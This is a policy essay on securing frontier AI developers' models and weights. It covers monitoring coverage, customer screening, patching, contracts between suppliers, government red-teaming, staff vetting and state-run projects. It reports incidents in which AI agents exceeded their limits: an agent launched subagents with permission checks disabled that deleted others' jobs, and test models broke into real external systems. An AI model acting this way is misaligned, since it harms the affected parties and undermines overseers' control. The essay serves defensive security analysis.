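According to the commentary, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in traffic of which 0.2% was sampled. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Under its roadmap, the company aims to have central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and to use AI to search them for threats from both people and models.

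Sampling works only if activity is recorded. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no logs to confirm this.

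Outsiders can help find such gaps. A staff member at the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. But the developer still has to monitor the system the rest of the time. Experts in the workshop behind *AI Security Priorities* ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance. Such frameworks would limit in advance what an agent can do, which also protects a company when its monitor fails.

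### Customers

A developer can check who is behind an account before granting access and can restrict its most dangerous models to selected customers. Anthropic, for example, released two versions of one model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with broad safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer restrictions, only to invited customers.

Developers have to keep screening customers after sign-up. A hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless, and a distillation attack may be spread across accounts that each look like a light user's. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models. It says it has caught several thieves who used a customer's stolen account or key to attack that customer, and that it could catch them only by comparing many requests over time.

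Some customers chose Anthropic because it promised not to keep their data. A hospital may reasonably worry that 30 days of stored prompts will give an attacker something new to steal. The developer has to weigh these concerns for each service, and it could reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the records and limiting who can search them.

### Patching and incident response

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A company that installs updates every 30 days takes 15 days on average to install a new fix. Daily updates reduce the average to 12 hours, which is still too long. Many flaws never attract an attacker, so developers don't have to fix everything within hours, but they must know immediately which of their exposed systems contain a new flaw and be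 able to disconnect those systems until a fix is ready.

When an attack succeeds, the developer's first decisions concern the business as much as security. Shutting down a cluster may interrupt thousands of customers or waste days of training, while leaving it on may let the attacker take more. Someone with authority over both business and security has to be on call at all hours. Government investigators can later identify the attacker or trace stolen files abroad, but they need the logs the developer preserved.

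### Where responsibility passes between companies

Several companies often divide the developer's share of the security work. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, but a developer that rents its machines shares the work with at least three other parties.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its users and permission to reach the weights | The provider's administrators and the inside of the chip |
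| Cloud provider | Servers, storage, networks and the software that manages them | Whether a particular use of the weights is normal |
| Data-centre owner | Doors, guards, power and cooling | What the machines are doing |
| Chipmaker | Chip design, built-in software and its security updates | Whether anyone has installed the updates |

A security flaw can stay open too long even if everyone meets their own deadline. Suppose a chipmaker releases a fix, the cloud provider tests it for seven days, and the developer then waits another 14 days because installing it would interrupt a training run. If the contracts give each party 14 days, both have complied, yet the flaw has stayed open for 21 days after the fix was released. A better contract would set one deadline for the whole process and name the person who can stop the training run.

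Evidence of an intruder can also be split among companies. The data-centre owner knows that a technician entered at 2 a.m., the cloud provider knows that a server restarted at 2.10, and the developer knows that somebody read the weights at 2.15. Each event may be routine, and only a person with all three logs would see the pattern. Developers can negotiate for the suppliers' logs in advance, since the suppliers' lawyers may be less willing to share them after a theft.

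The division of work also changes as companies grow. In October, Anthropic added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own data centres and running more models on "bare metal" machines, which lack a provider's usual management layer. These changes remove some outsiders from the system but give Anthropic work that a cloud company used to do. Anthropic also warned in August that its attack surface was growing as it added computers from providers whose security varied.

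Anthropic's current protections do not cover sophisticated insiders. How much this leaves out depends partly on whether "insiders" includes cloud-company staff with access to the machines. Another company runs their background checks, and Anthropic cannot fire them.

Developers also divide responsibility for security with outside testing firms. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, running without cyber safeguards, broke into real computer systems from an outside evaluator's environment that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic describes this as a failure of operational security but says its own internal security did not contribute. These statements are compatible because the evaluator ran the environment, while Anthropic supplied the model and generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

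Anthropic now asks evaluators to cut off internet access by default, check the isolation before every evaluation and monitor models as they work. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and what its review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

### What the leading developers promise

The three best-known developers describe their security in different terms, which makes their promises hard to compare.

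| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Security promised | Maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections | Safeguards before release at "High" capability, and during development at "Critical" | "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks |
| Attackers covered | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Depends on the safeguards chosen | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
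| Who decides whether it is enough | Chief executive and a responsible officer | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee | Mainly the company itself |

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They don't correspond exactly to a RAND level, though *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges the leading companies to be at roughly SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends SL4 only for the industry as a whole, once models can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research. The company says it cannot commit to that level on its own.

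Anthropic's current approach is weaker than its earlier one. Its first policy, written in 2023, was built around "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, it would require stricter protection against misuse and theft. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that public goals are not commitments and that Anthropic judges its own arguments.

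Anthropic's reasoning about stolen weights holds when a thief could take an equally good model from a careless rival, but not when Anthropic is ahead and nobody else has such a model to steal. The policy partly covers the second case. Anthropic would delay development if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. But a developer seldom has clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, so this commitment may rarely apply.

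Google, by contrast, has strengthened its promise, so its 2025 statement about SL2 is out of date. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework* adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These are roughly the attackers RAND assigns to SL3, but an outsider cannot tell from the label "2+" whether Google has adopted all the SL3 measures. The commentary also criticises the framework's limited external accountability. The previous version reserved Google's highest protection, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

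OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest rule for unreleased models. It requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details of this extra security vague or missing, and found the same problem in other companies' plans for protecting higher-risk models.

Outside checks have mostly covered subjects other than security. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, not the one on protecting the weights. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but it could follow them and still have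 poor security. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. This check is useful, but those employees depend on the company for their salaries.

### Three incidents

In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned how its researchers designed their models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, so an agency watching hostile states probably couldn't have warned OpenAI. A standard that kept sensitive designs out of general chat channels could have limited the loss. Better daily security operations might have stopped the break-in, though the public account doesn't explain how the hacker got in. Protecting the model weights would not have helped, because the hacker took design information.

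The case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows what an insider can do. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. According to prosecutors, he began uploading confidential material to a personal account in May 2022, and a Chinese start-up offered him a senior post within weeks. Intelligence about the start-up might therefore have arrived too late to prevent the first theft, but it could still have shortened the copying, which went on for about a year.

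A standard could have required Google to restrict such uploads and keep technical secrets in separate compartments, but daily monitoring mattered most. Prosecutors said a colleague later scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. A company can compare badge records with employees' login locations, but an outside agency normally has neither.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Intelligence about foreign attackers would not have helped, because there was no foreign attacker. A standard for isolating tests could have helped if OpenAI had followed it. The best evidence that better operation would have helped is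 OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, which concludes that guardrails the company already used in its commercial service would have detected the activity.

Better operation would probably have prevented or reduced the harm in all three cases, while intelligence would have helped at most a little. However, this comparison is biased because it includes only incidents that became public. It would miss a state that copied a model without leaving a trace, and intelligence should be most valuable against that kind of attacker.

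### Security against research speed

Security takes researchers' time, and the leading developers have recently slowed development somewhat to improve it. In April 2026, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

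OpenAI made a similar choice. In August, it announced stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the company had not said when its largest reinforcement-learning run would resume.

These efforts were temporary, whereas permanent controls slow research every day. A developer loses about 18 days of research a year to a measure that slows it by 5%, and 73 days to one that slows it by 20%. Suppose a developer leads its closest rival by 90 days and a theft would wipe out that lead. The 5% slowdown is then worthwhile only if the measure cuts the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. If the lead over the likely thief is 365 days, a cut of five points is enough.

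This arithmetic helps explain why developers and governments disagree. A government worries about a foreign state that may be a year behind, while a developer also worries about an American rival that could overtake it next month without stealing anything. The calculation measures only the developer's lead, not the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much the strictest controls slow research. Anthropic set out to make one by building a small research environment under extreme security. *Previous goals* (2026) reports that in May the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to free people for its general hardening work. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it was running workloads in prototypes to test the loss of productivity,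 but had not focused on corresponding physical controls. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The delay was defensible, since fixing many ordinary weaknesses probably protects better against most attackers than a small prototype does. But the general hardening is not due until July 2027, and the goal for that date is to complete only a strong majority of the planned improvements. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, so the model most worth stealing could exist before the protection is in place.

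Some security measures barely slow research. A hardware security key adds seconds to a login, and deleting a forgotten copy of the weights takes no research time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how stricter rules would affect their work. Their answers could show which rules would hinder research most. Researchers may accept working in a locked room more readily than waiting two days for permission to run an experiment.

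### Whether to secure unreleased models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that a developer that cannot protect everything equally should start with internal models that are riskier than its best public one. These models may be more capable or have fewer safeguards, they often have access to the systems that train other models, and outsiders know little about them. The essay proposes protecting them at least against the standard operations of leading state agencies, the threat that RAND's SL4 addresses.

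Such models already exist. In August 2026, Anthropic had a stronger model called "Model 2" and no plans at the time to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The same month, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released.

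An unreleased model is easier to isolate because it has no outside customers. A company can also try strict controls on a few hundred employees before extending them to everyone. But the newest model is the one researchers most want to experiment with, and thousands of AI agents may be running on it, so strict network controls would interfere with the company's most valuable work.

The proposal also depends on identifying the models it should cover. OpenAI's rule applies once a model reaches Critical capability or the company expects it to. A small team's modified version might never undergo the tests that would show it had reached that level. A model just below the threshold could also be much more dangerous than any model on sale. Sorting every internal version automatically, as the essay suggests, would catch more of these cases than waiting for a formal evaluation.

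The extra protection also loses much of its value on release day. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who copied Fable from a serving cluster would also have Mythos, which is available only by invitation. Giving stronger protection only to Mythos would achieve little. A developer should therefore apply the extra protection first to its strongest unreleased model and any copies without safeguards, and use the months before release to strengthen the clusters that will serve the model to customers.

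## Government testing, staff vetting and secure sites

Developers run their own security, but they cannot test their defenses against a foreign intelligence service's secret methods or search classified files for a job applicant's name. In June 2026, President Trump told the national security agencies to offer developers help with tasks like these.

### The offer in section 4(c)

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is mostly about how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Section 4(c), on protecting the technology, gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center.

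The first column below lists the help these partnerships "may include". The other columns describe what each kind would usually involve.

| Help | What agencies can add | What the developer has to open up |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Knowledge of attackers' plans and methods | Findings from its own logs |
| Joint AI red-team exercises | Experience of how states attack | Its models, its networks or both |
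| Personnel vetting | Investigators and intelligence files | Details about its staff |
| Joint security research that companies cannot do alone | Money and protected techniques | Designs and engineers' time |
| Physical and cyber security of data centres | Experience of guarding secret sites | Building plans and lists of suppliers |
| Technical support like that for defence contractors | Services such as the NSA's protective DNS | Some of its network traffic |

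The last item could open the NSA's services to developers that do no defence work.

Companies can decline any of the help listed in the memorandum, and the word "may" lets agencies leave out anything on the list. An agency could comply by sharing intelligence with two companies and vetting no one. The memorandum also depends on available funding and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Saying no may be harder for a developer with large federal contracts. Section 3 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Section 4(c) does not exclude a developer that has fallen out with the Pentagon, but officials might be slow to help one, even though its model weights would be just as attractive to a foreign state.

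Trump's memorandum replaced President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which had already made it policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services and to assist companies where necessary. On that subject, Biden mainly ordered reviews, giving officials 90 days to reconsider what intelligence to collect and 180 days to find weak points in the AI supply chain. Trump's list of practical help is more useful to a developer. However, Biden also called bringing skilled foreign AI researchers to the United States a national security priority, and Trump's memorandum has no equivalent.

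### Progress by the October deadline

Agencies were active around the deadline, but much of their visible work was not a section 4(c) partnership. By late August the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The September advisory on distillation addressed a threat named in section 4(c), but it was a public document, not a partnership.

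The deadline also fell while the agencies were reorganising. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes an NSA plan to create new mission centres, including one for AI, starting in October and reaching full capacity in January 2027. The CIA set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which had already approached Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, and its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to stop foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called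 the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

None of this establishes whether state specialists have attacked a developer's defences or vetted its staff under section 4(c). Agencies would have good reasons to keep such work secret, and they have kept other work with developers secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The talks began in the summer and stayed private for months. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work from the companies.

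That episode gives the agencies a direct interest in the developers' security, and it is also a reason for some public accounting. The government could publish how many developers have received each kind of help without naming them or revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### State red teams

The phrase "AI red-team exercises" in section 4(c) is ambiguous. In the AI industry it usually means trying to make a model do something harmful. The TRAINS Taskforce, an earlier federal group that NIST describes, did that kind of work, and its members included the NSA and ten national laboratories. An agency could satisfy section 4(c) with that kind of work alone, without ever trying to steal a model's weights. To protect against theft, the developer needs the agency to try to reach the weights through its networks, buildings and staff.

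An exercise of this kind might run as follows:

1. The developer and the agency agree on the targets, the limits and a person on each side who can stop the exercise.
2. The developer stores a dummy file, as large as the real weights, behind the same protections.
3. The red team spends several weeks trying to copy the file, without most of the developer's security staff knowing.
4. The two sides compare what the team did with what the defenders noticed.
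5. The developer fixes the weaknesses, and the team tries again.

In the proposal for a sprint to SL5, Nevo suggests quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use physical break-ins, deception and zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. They would also start some tests with an employee's credentials, to see whether the defences could stop an insider. The CIA's role would need careful limits, since US law bars it from internal security functions.

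A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that n failures leave plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Exercises without a successful theft | Time at one a quarter | Chance of success per attempt that is still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | up to 53% |
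| 12 | 3 years | up to 22% |
| 20 | 5 years | up to 14% |
| 59 | nearly 15 years | up to 5% |

After a year in which a state red team finds no way in, an equally skilled attacker could still have an even chance of getting in. This estimate also assumes that the defences stay the same, which they won't. State red teams are therefore much better at finding holes than at certifying that none are left, and a developer should worry if its exercises never turn up any.

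If the NSA uses a zero-day against a developer in a test, the developer's logs may record it. The developer will want the flaw fixed, but once the software maker issues an update, the NSA can no longer use the flaw against foreign targets. The agency can avoid this by asking the developer to give the testing team the access the zero-day would have provided. The test still shows whether the developer can detect and contain an intruder, which is probably the more important question when an attacker can always find another flaw.

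Staffing is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. If five developers each had four exercises a year, and each exercise occupied 15 specialists for six weeks, the work would take 1,800 person-weeks, or about 39 full-time people. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, though few of them have the right skills. When the agency founded its AI Security Center, a former Pentagon official told Axios that the government didn't have enough people who could secure AI (*NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks*, 2023).

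Winning developers' trust may be harder than finding staff. A successful red team could obtain customer records, unreleased designs and a detailed map of the developer's weaknesses. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models and occasionally slows their release, so a developer may hesitate to show the agency its security flaws. A written rule could require the red team to give every finding to the developer, destroy what it copied, and keep the results from officials who deal with releases. The rule would work better if someone outside the NSA checked compliance.

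### What a security clearance does

A personal clearance is the government's judgement that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. A federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, has to sponsor each applicant and show that they need access. Applicants fill in a long form about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and may interview people who know the applicant, and an official then weighs the risks. Clearances normally go only to US citizens.

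A facility clearance covers a company rather than a building. To get one, the company needs a sponsor, usually an agency that wants to give it classified work. Officials examine who owns and influences the company, including foreign investors, and its most senior managers need personal clearances. The company needs additional permission to store classified material in a particular building.

The security clearance system fits frontier developers badly. It determines whether a person may see government secrets, but most people who handle model weights never need to see any. A developer that does no classified work normally has no sponsor for clearances. Requiring clearances for the whole research staff would also exclude many researchers. A developer mostly needs a narrower check, in which its staff in sensitive roles are screened against information that only the government has. Section 4(c)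 is broad enough to allow this.

Background checks may be getting faster. An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most federal background investigations, said that AI was taking checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software makes many small decisions and passes the results to a person. Faster checks should help honest applicants with ordinary lives, but they won't necessarily catch more spies, because a foreign intelligence service will try to give its agent an ordinary-looking life too.

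### Vetting by access

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes matching the depth of each check to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would also face questions about "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous checks.

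Grading vetting by access saves a great deal of work. Suppose that a developer has 3,000 employees, and that a full investigation takes 40 hours, a review of foreign contacts five hours and a list check half an hour. Fully investigating everyone would take 120,000 hours. Investigating 100 people fully, reviewing the contacts of 900 and checking the other 2,000 against lists would take 9,500 hours. Graded vetting protects algorithmic know-how less well, because far more people know a valuable training method than can copy the weights. To protect its methods equally well, the developer would have to investigate many more people fully.

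State privacy law complicates vetting by private employers. In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state rules for a few defined roles.

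The right to a copy protects people from mistakes, though. If a check wrongly flags one honest person in 50, and a developer vets 1,000 people without that right, about 20 employees would lose sensitive work and never learn why. A cleared reviewer independent of both the agency and the employer could examine the file on their behalf. This would be slower, but it would preserve some protection without showing the evidence to a real spy.

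Vetting also creates files that are worth stealing. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service could use similar files on an AI company's staff to learn who was in debt and who had relatives it could threaten.

Recent cases show how much depends on checks after hiring. A Chinese start-up offered Linwei Ding a job after he had joined Google, so even a perfect pre-employment check might have found nothing. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent US residence, with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording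 law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. It is therefore too early to say that intelligence files could have prevented the alleged recording.

Developers are hiring people from the intelligence agencies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Most counterintelligence jobs in the industry pay between $200,000 and $500,000, well above government salaries (The Straits Times' *Help wanted*). These recruits know how spies approach people, and they can train staff and notice warning signs. But they lose access to secret databases when they leave government, and each departure leaves the agencies with one fewer person to provide the help described in section 4(c).

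### The cost of excluding foreign researchers

Some officials considered going beyond vetting and barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order, according to reporting that Just Security cites. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing two of its models to any foreign person, including anyone inside the United States. Anthropic therefore had to cut off its own foreign staff's access to the models until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

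About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. This includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so a ban on foreign nationals would affect fewer people, but it could still do serious damage. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% earned their first degree in China, and 72% of China-educated researchers now work at American institutions.

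A ban on foreign staff could also cause the leaks it is meant to prevent. A researcher who already knows a company's best methods will take that knowledge to the next job, and China is recruiting such researchers. A company can reduce the risk from current employees by limiting their access and keeping logs, but it has little control over people it has pushed out. Nationality is also a poor guide to individual conduct, and a ban would not reduce the risk from an American employee with gambling debts.

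The argument for some restrictions is strongest for Chinese citizens in a few roles. Exceptions in export rules let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. US policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. Just Security proposes keeping such employees away from tests meant to draw out weapons information, and basing any other restrictions on their contacts and conduct. This is a better balance than a ban, though a Chinese researcher with family in China may be open to pressure without having done anything wrong.

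### The proposed sprint to SL5

Nevo's proposal appears in a collection from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It would combine these kinds of help in one national programme lasting two to three years, with the White House coordinating the agencies.

| Area | Main work | Proposed agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code AI companies depend on, replace unsafe parts, and prove mathematically that critical parts work as specified | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
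| Hardware | Give chipmakers better protection against tampering, build test sites, and map the supply chain | Commerce Department, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with CISA or CAISI |
| People | Screen sensitive staff, limit their access, and protect those under threat | CISA, CAISI and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Buildings | Study feasibility, build small pilots, then full-scale secure data centres | Defense and Energy departments, with CAISI for the study |
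| Shared support | Quarterly red-teaming and a dedicated intelligence programme | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

Nevo argues that having the option of SL5 would not in itself slow AI progress. This is mostly right for research and pilot buildings, which can proceed alongside the developers' own work. But the option is less valuable if a developer can't use it quickly. A finished building would not help much if it took another year to vet the staff and move the software in.

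Hardware research is one example of work that companies cannot do alone. The US government has techniques for protecting equipment from an enemy who captures it, and it has declined to share some of them. Nevo wants agencies to license or release this technology so that chipmakers can include it in standard designs. But commercial chips are sold around the world, so a foreign laboratory can buy one and take it apart. Agencies would have to identify the techniques that still work when an enemy understands them, and release only those.

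Nevo gives no total budget, only a figure of "tens of billions" of dollars for the full-scale data centres, which the government would own and run through partnerships similar to those at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Much of that money would pay for chips, power and buildings that would be needed anyway, so the extra cost of security is the more useful number. As an illustration, suppose a site costs $20 billion, security accounts for a fifth of that, and the site cuts the chance of theft from 6.3% to 1%. The extra $4 billion would be worth spending if a theft would cost society more than about $75 billion. The case for the spending therefore depends on how much damage a stolen model could do.

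The pilots would be cheaper and would run finished models but not pretrain new ones (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training). Nevo suggests that they could also serve as emergency shelters for a model found after training to need strong protection. Moving a model there would help only if the developer deleted every other copy and nobody had already stolen one. The pilots also couldn't protect a model while the developer was still training it elsewhere.

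NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up a plan that should include high-security AI computing facilities for the national security agencies. Using one of these facilities as a pilot site for developers would probably be faster than building a separate one. Nevo's proposed division of work also needs updating, because it gives a role in several areas to CISA, which has been depleted.

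Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that government measures should be cheap, or clearly beneficial, even if the feared risks never appear. The software audits, red-teaming and graded vetting in Nevo's plan would pass this test, since ordinary criminals attack developers too. The full-scale data centres would not, so it makes sense to delay paying for them until the pilots have produced results.

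### State-run development

A government could also take over the development of frontier models or run it jointly with the companies. It could then order security measures instead of offering help. Its counterintelligence officers would work inside the project with full access to secret files, and managers would not have to choose between fixing a security weakness and beating a rival to market.

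The strongest argument for a single project is that it would give thieves fewer targets. Suppose four developers have models of similar ability, and each has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A single project with the same defences would have a 5% chance, and it could probably afford better defences.

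This comparison leaves out two things. Every hostile intelligence service would concentrate on the single site, which would raise its risk and make sabotage there more damaging. More importantly, companies outside the project would still have their own models, and a thief who failed at the government site could steal one nearly as good from them. The project would greatly reduce the risk of theft only if the government also absorbed, stopped or secured those companies, and the project was supposed to avoid the need to secure them.

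The government's security record is another reason for doubt. The Manhattan Project had isolated sites, vetted staff and strict limits on what each worker could know, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that security researchers widely traced to the NSA. These failures show that government ownership alone does not bring a project up to SL5. They are not evidence that companies would do better, since the agencies have faced far more determined spies for far longer.

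A state project would also have fewer researchers and move more slowly. If it required ordinary security clearances, it would exclude most researchers who aren't citizens, and some citizens would refuse to join a military programme. Government purchasing is slow, and a security rule that delays every experiment by a week would slow all frontier development instead of one company's.

The most serious objection to a state project is that it would concentrate power. A developer can currently refuse to let the government use its model for a particular purpose, and the government can buy from someone else. NSPM-11 is already meant to limit a company's ability to switch off systems the military uses. In a state project, there would be no separate company that could refuse. The same officials would control the most capable model, decide how to use it, and be able to classify evidence of their misuse.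 Courts and Congress would have trouble supervising activities they were not allowed to know about.

Joint operation could avoid some of this. The government could own a secure site while a developer kept its model, employed the researchers and sold less sensitive models from its ordinary data centres. A contract would have to specify who could copy the weights, who could change the model and who could shut it down. At least one of these powers should require both sides to agree, just as two people have to approve an export of the weights. Developers could share the site without sharing their research if each had its own locked area and encryption keys.

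An allied version would spread the cost and ease the shortage of staff. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), a Hoover Institution paper, Philip Zelikow and colleagues argued for a coalition defence against hostile uses of AI. If Britain, Canada and Japan joined a shared project with their companies, each government could vet its own citizens, and fewer researchers would have to be left out. US rules on military technology already accept an allied government's clearance in some cases. But the partners would have to check one another's vetting. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that Klaus Fuchs was safe when he came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and he was spying for the Soviet Union.

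## When government moves from advice to control over releases

The help offered in the June memorandum was voluntary, as was almost everything else between the US government and the frontier developers at the start of 2026. By December, officials had made one developer withdraw two models, asked another to limit a launch, and reportedly asked several to pause a line of research. The government also wants these companies to tell it about break-ins, weak defences and dangerous capabilities, but a company has more reason to keep quiet about them if the people it tells can stop its next launch.

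### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, can examine unreleased models only because developers let it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, when the unit was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

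Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. CAISI can test models before and after release. Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the testing can take place in classified environments and that specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

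The developer mostly gets expertise in return. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds technical, scientific and national security knowledge to the company's own tests. Microsoft and government scientists also plan to build shared datasets and testing procedures, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. The agreements are voluntary, so they let CAISI warn a developer about a model but not block its release.

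CAISI lacks the manpower, technical staff and computing power of the companies it tests, according to Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET (Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). It also has no permanent basis in law. In spring 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the post. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. That worry is understandable because CAISI judges Anthropic's models, but many of the people who know frontier models well enough to test them have worked for a developer.

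### The order of 2 June

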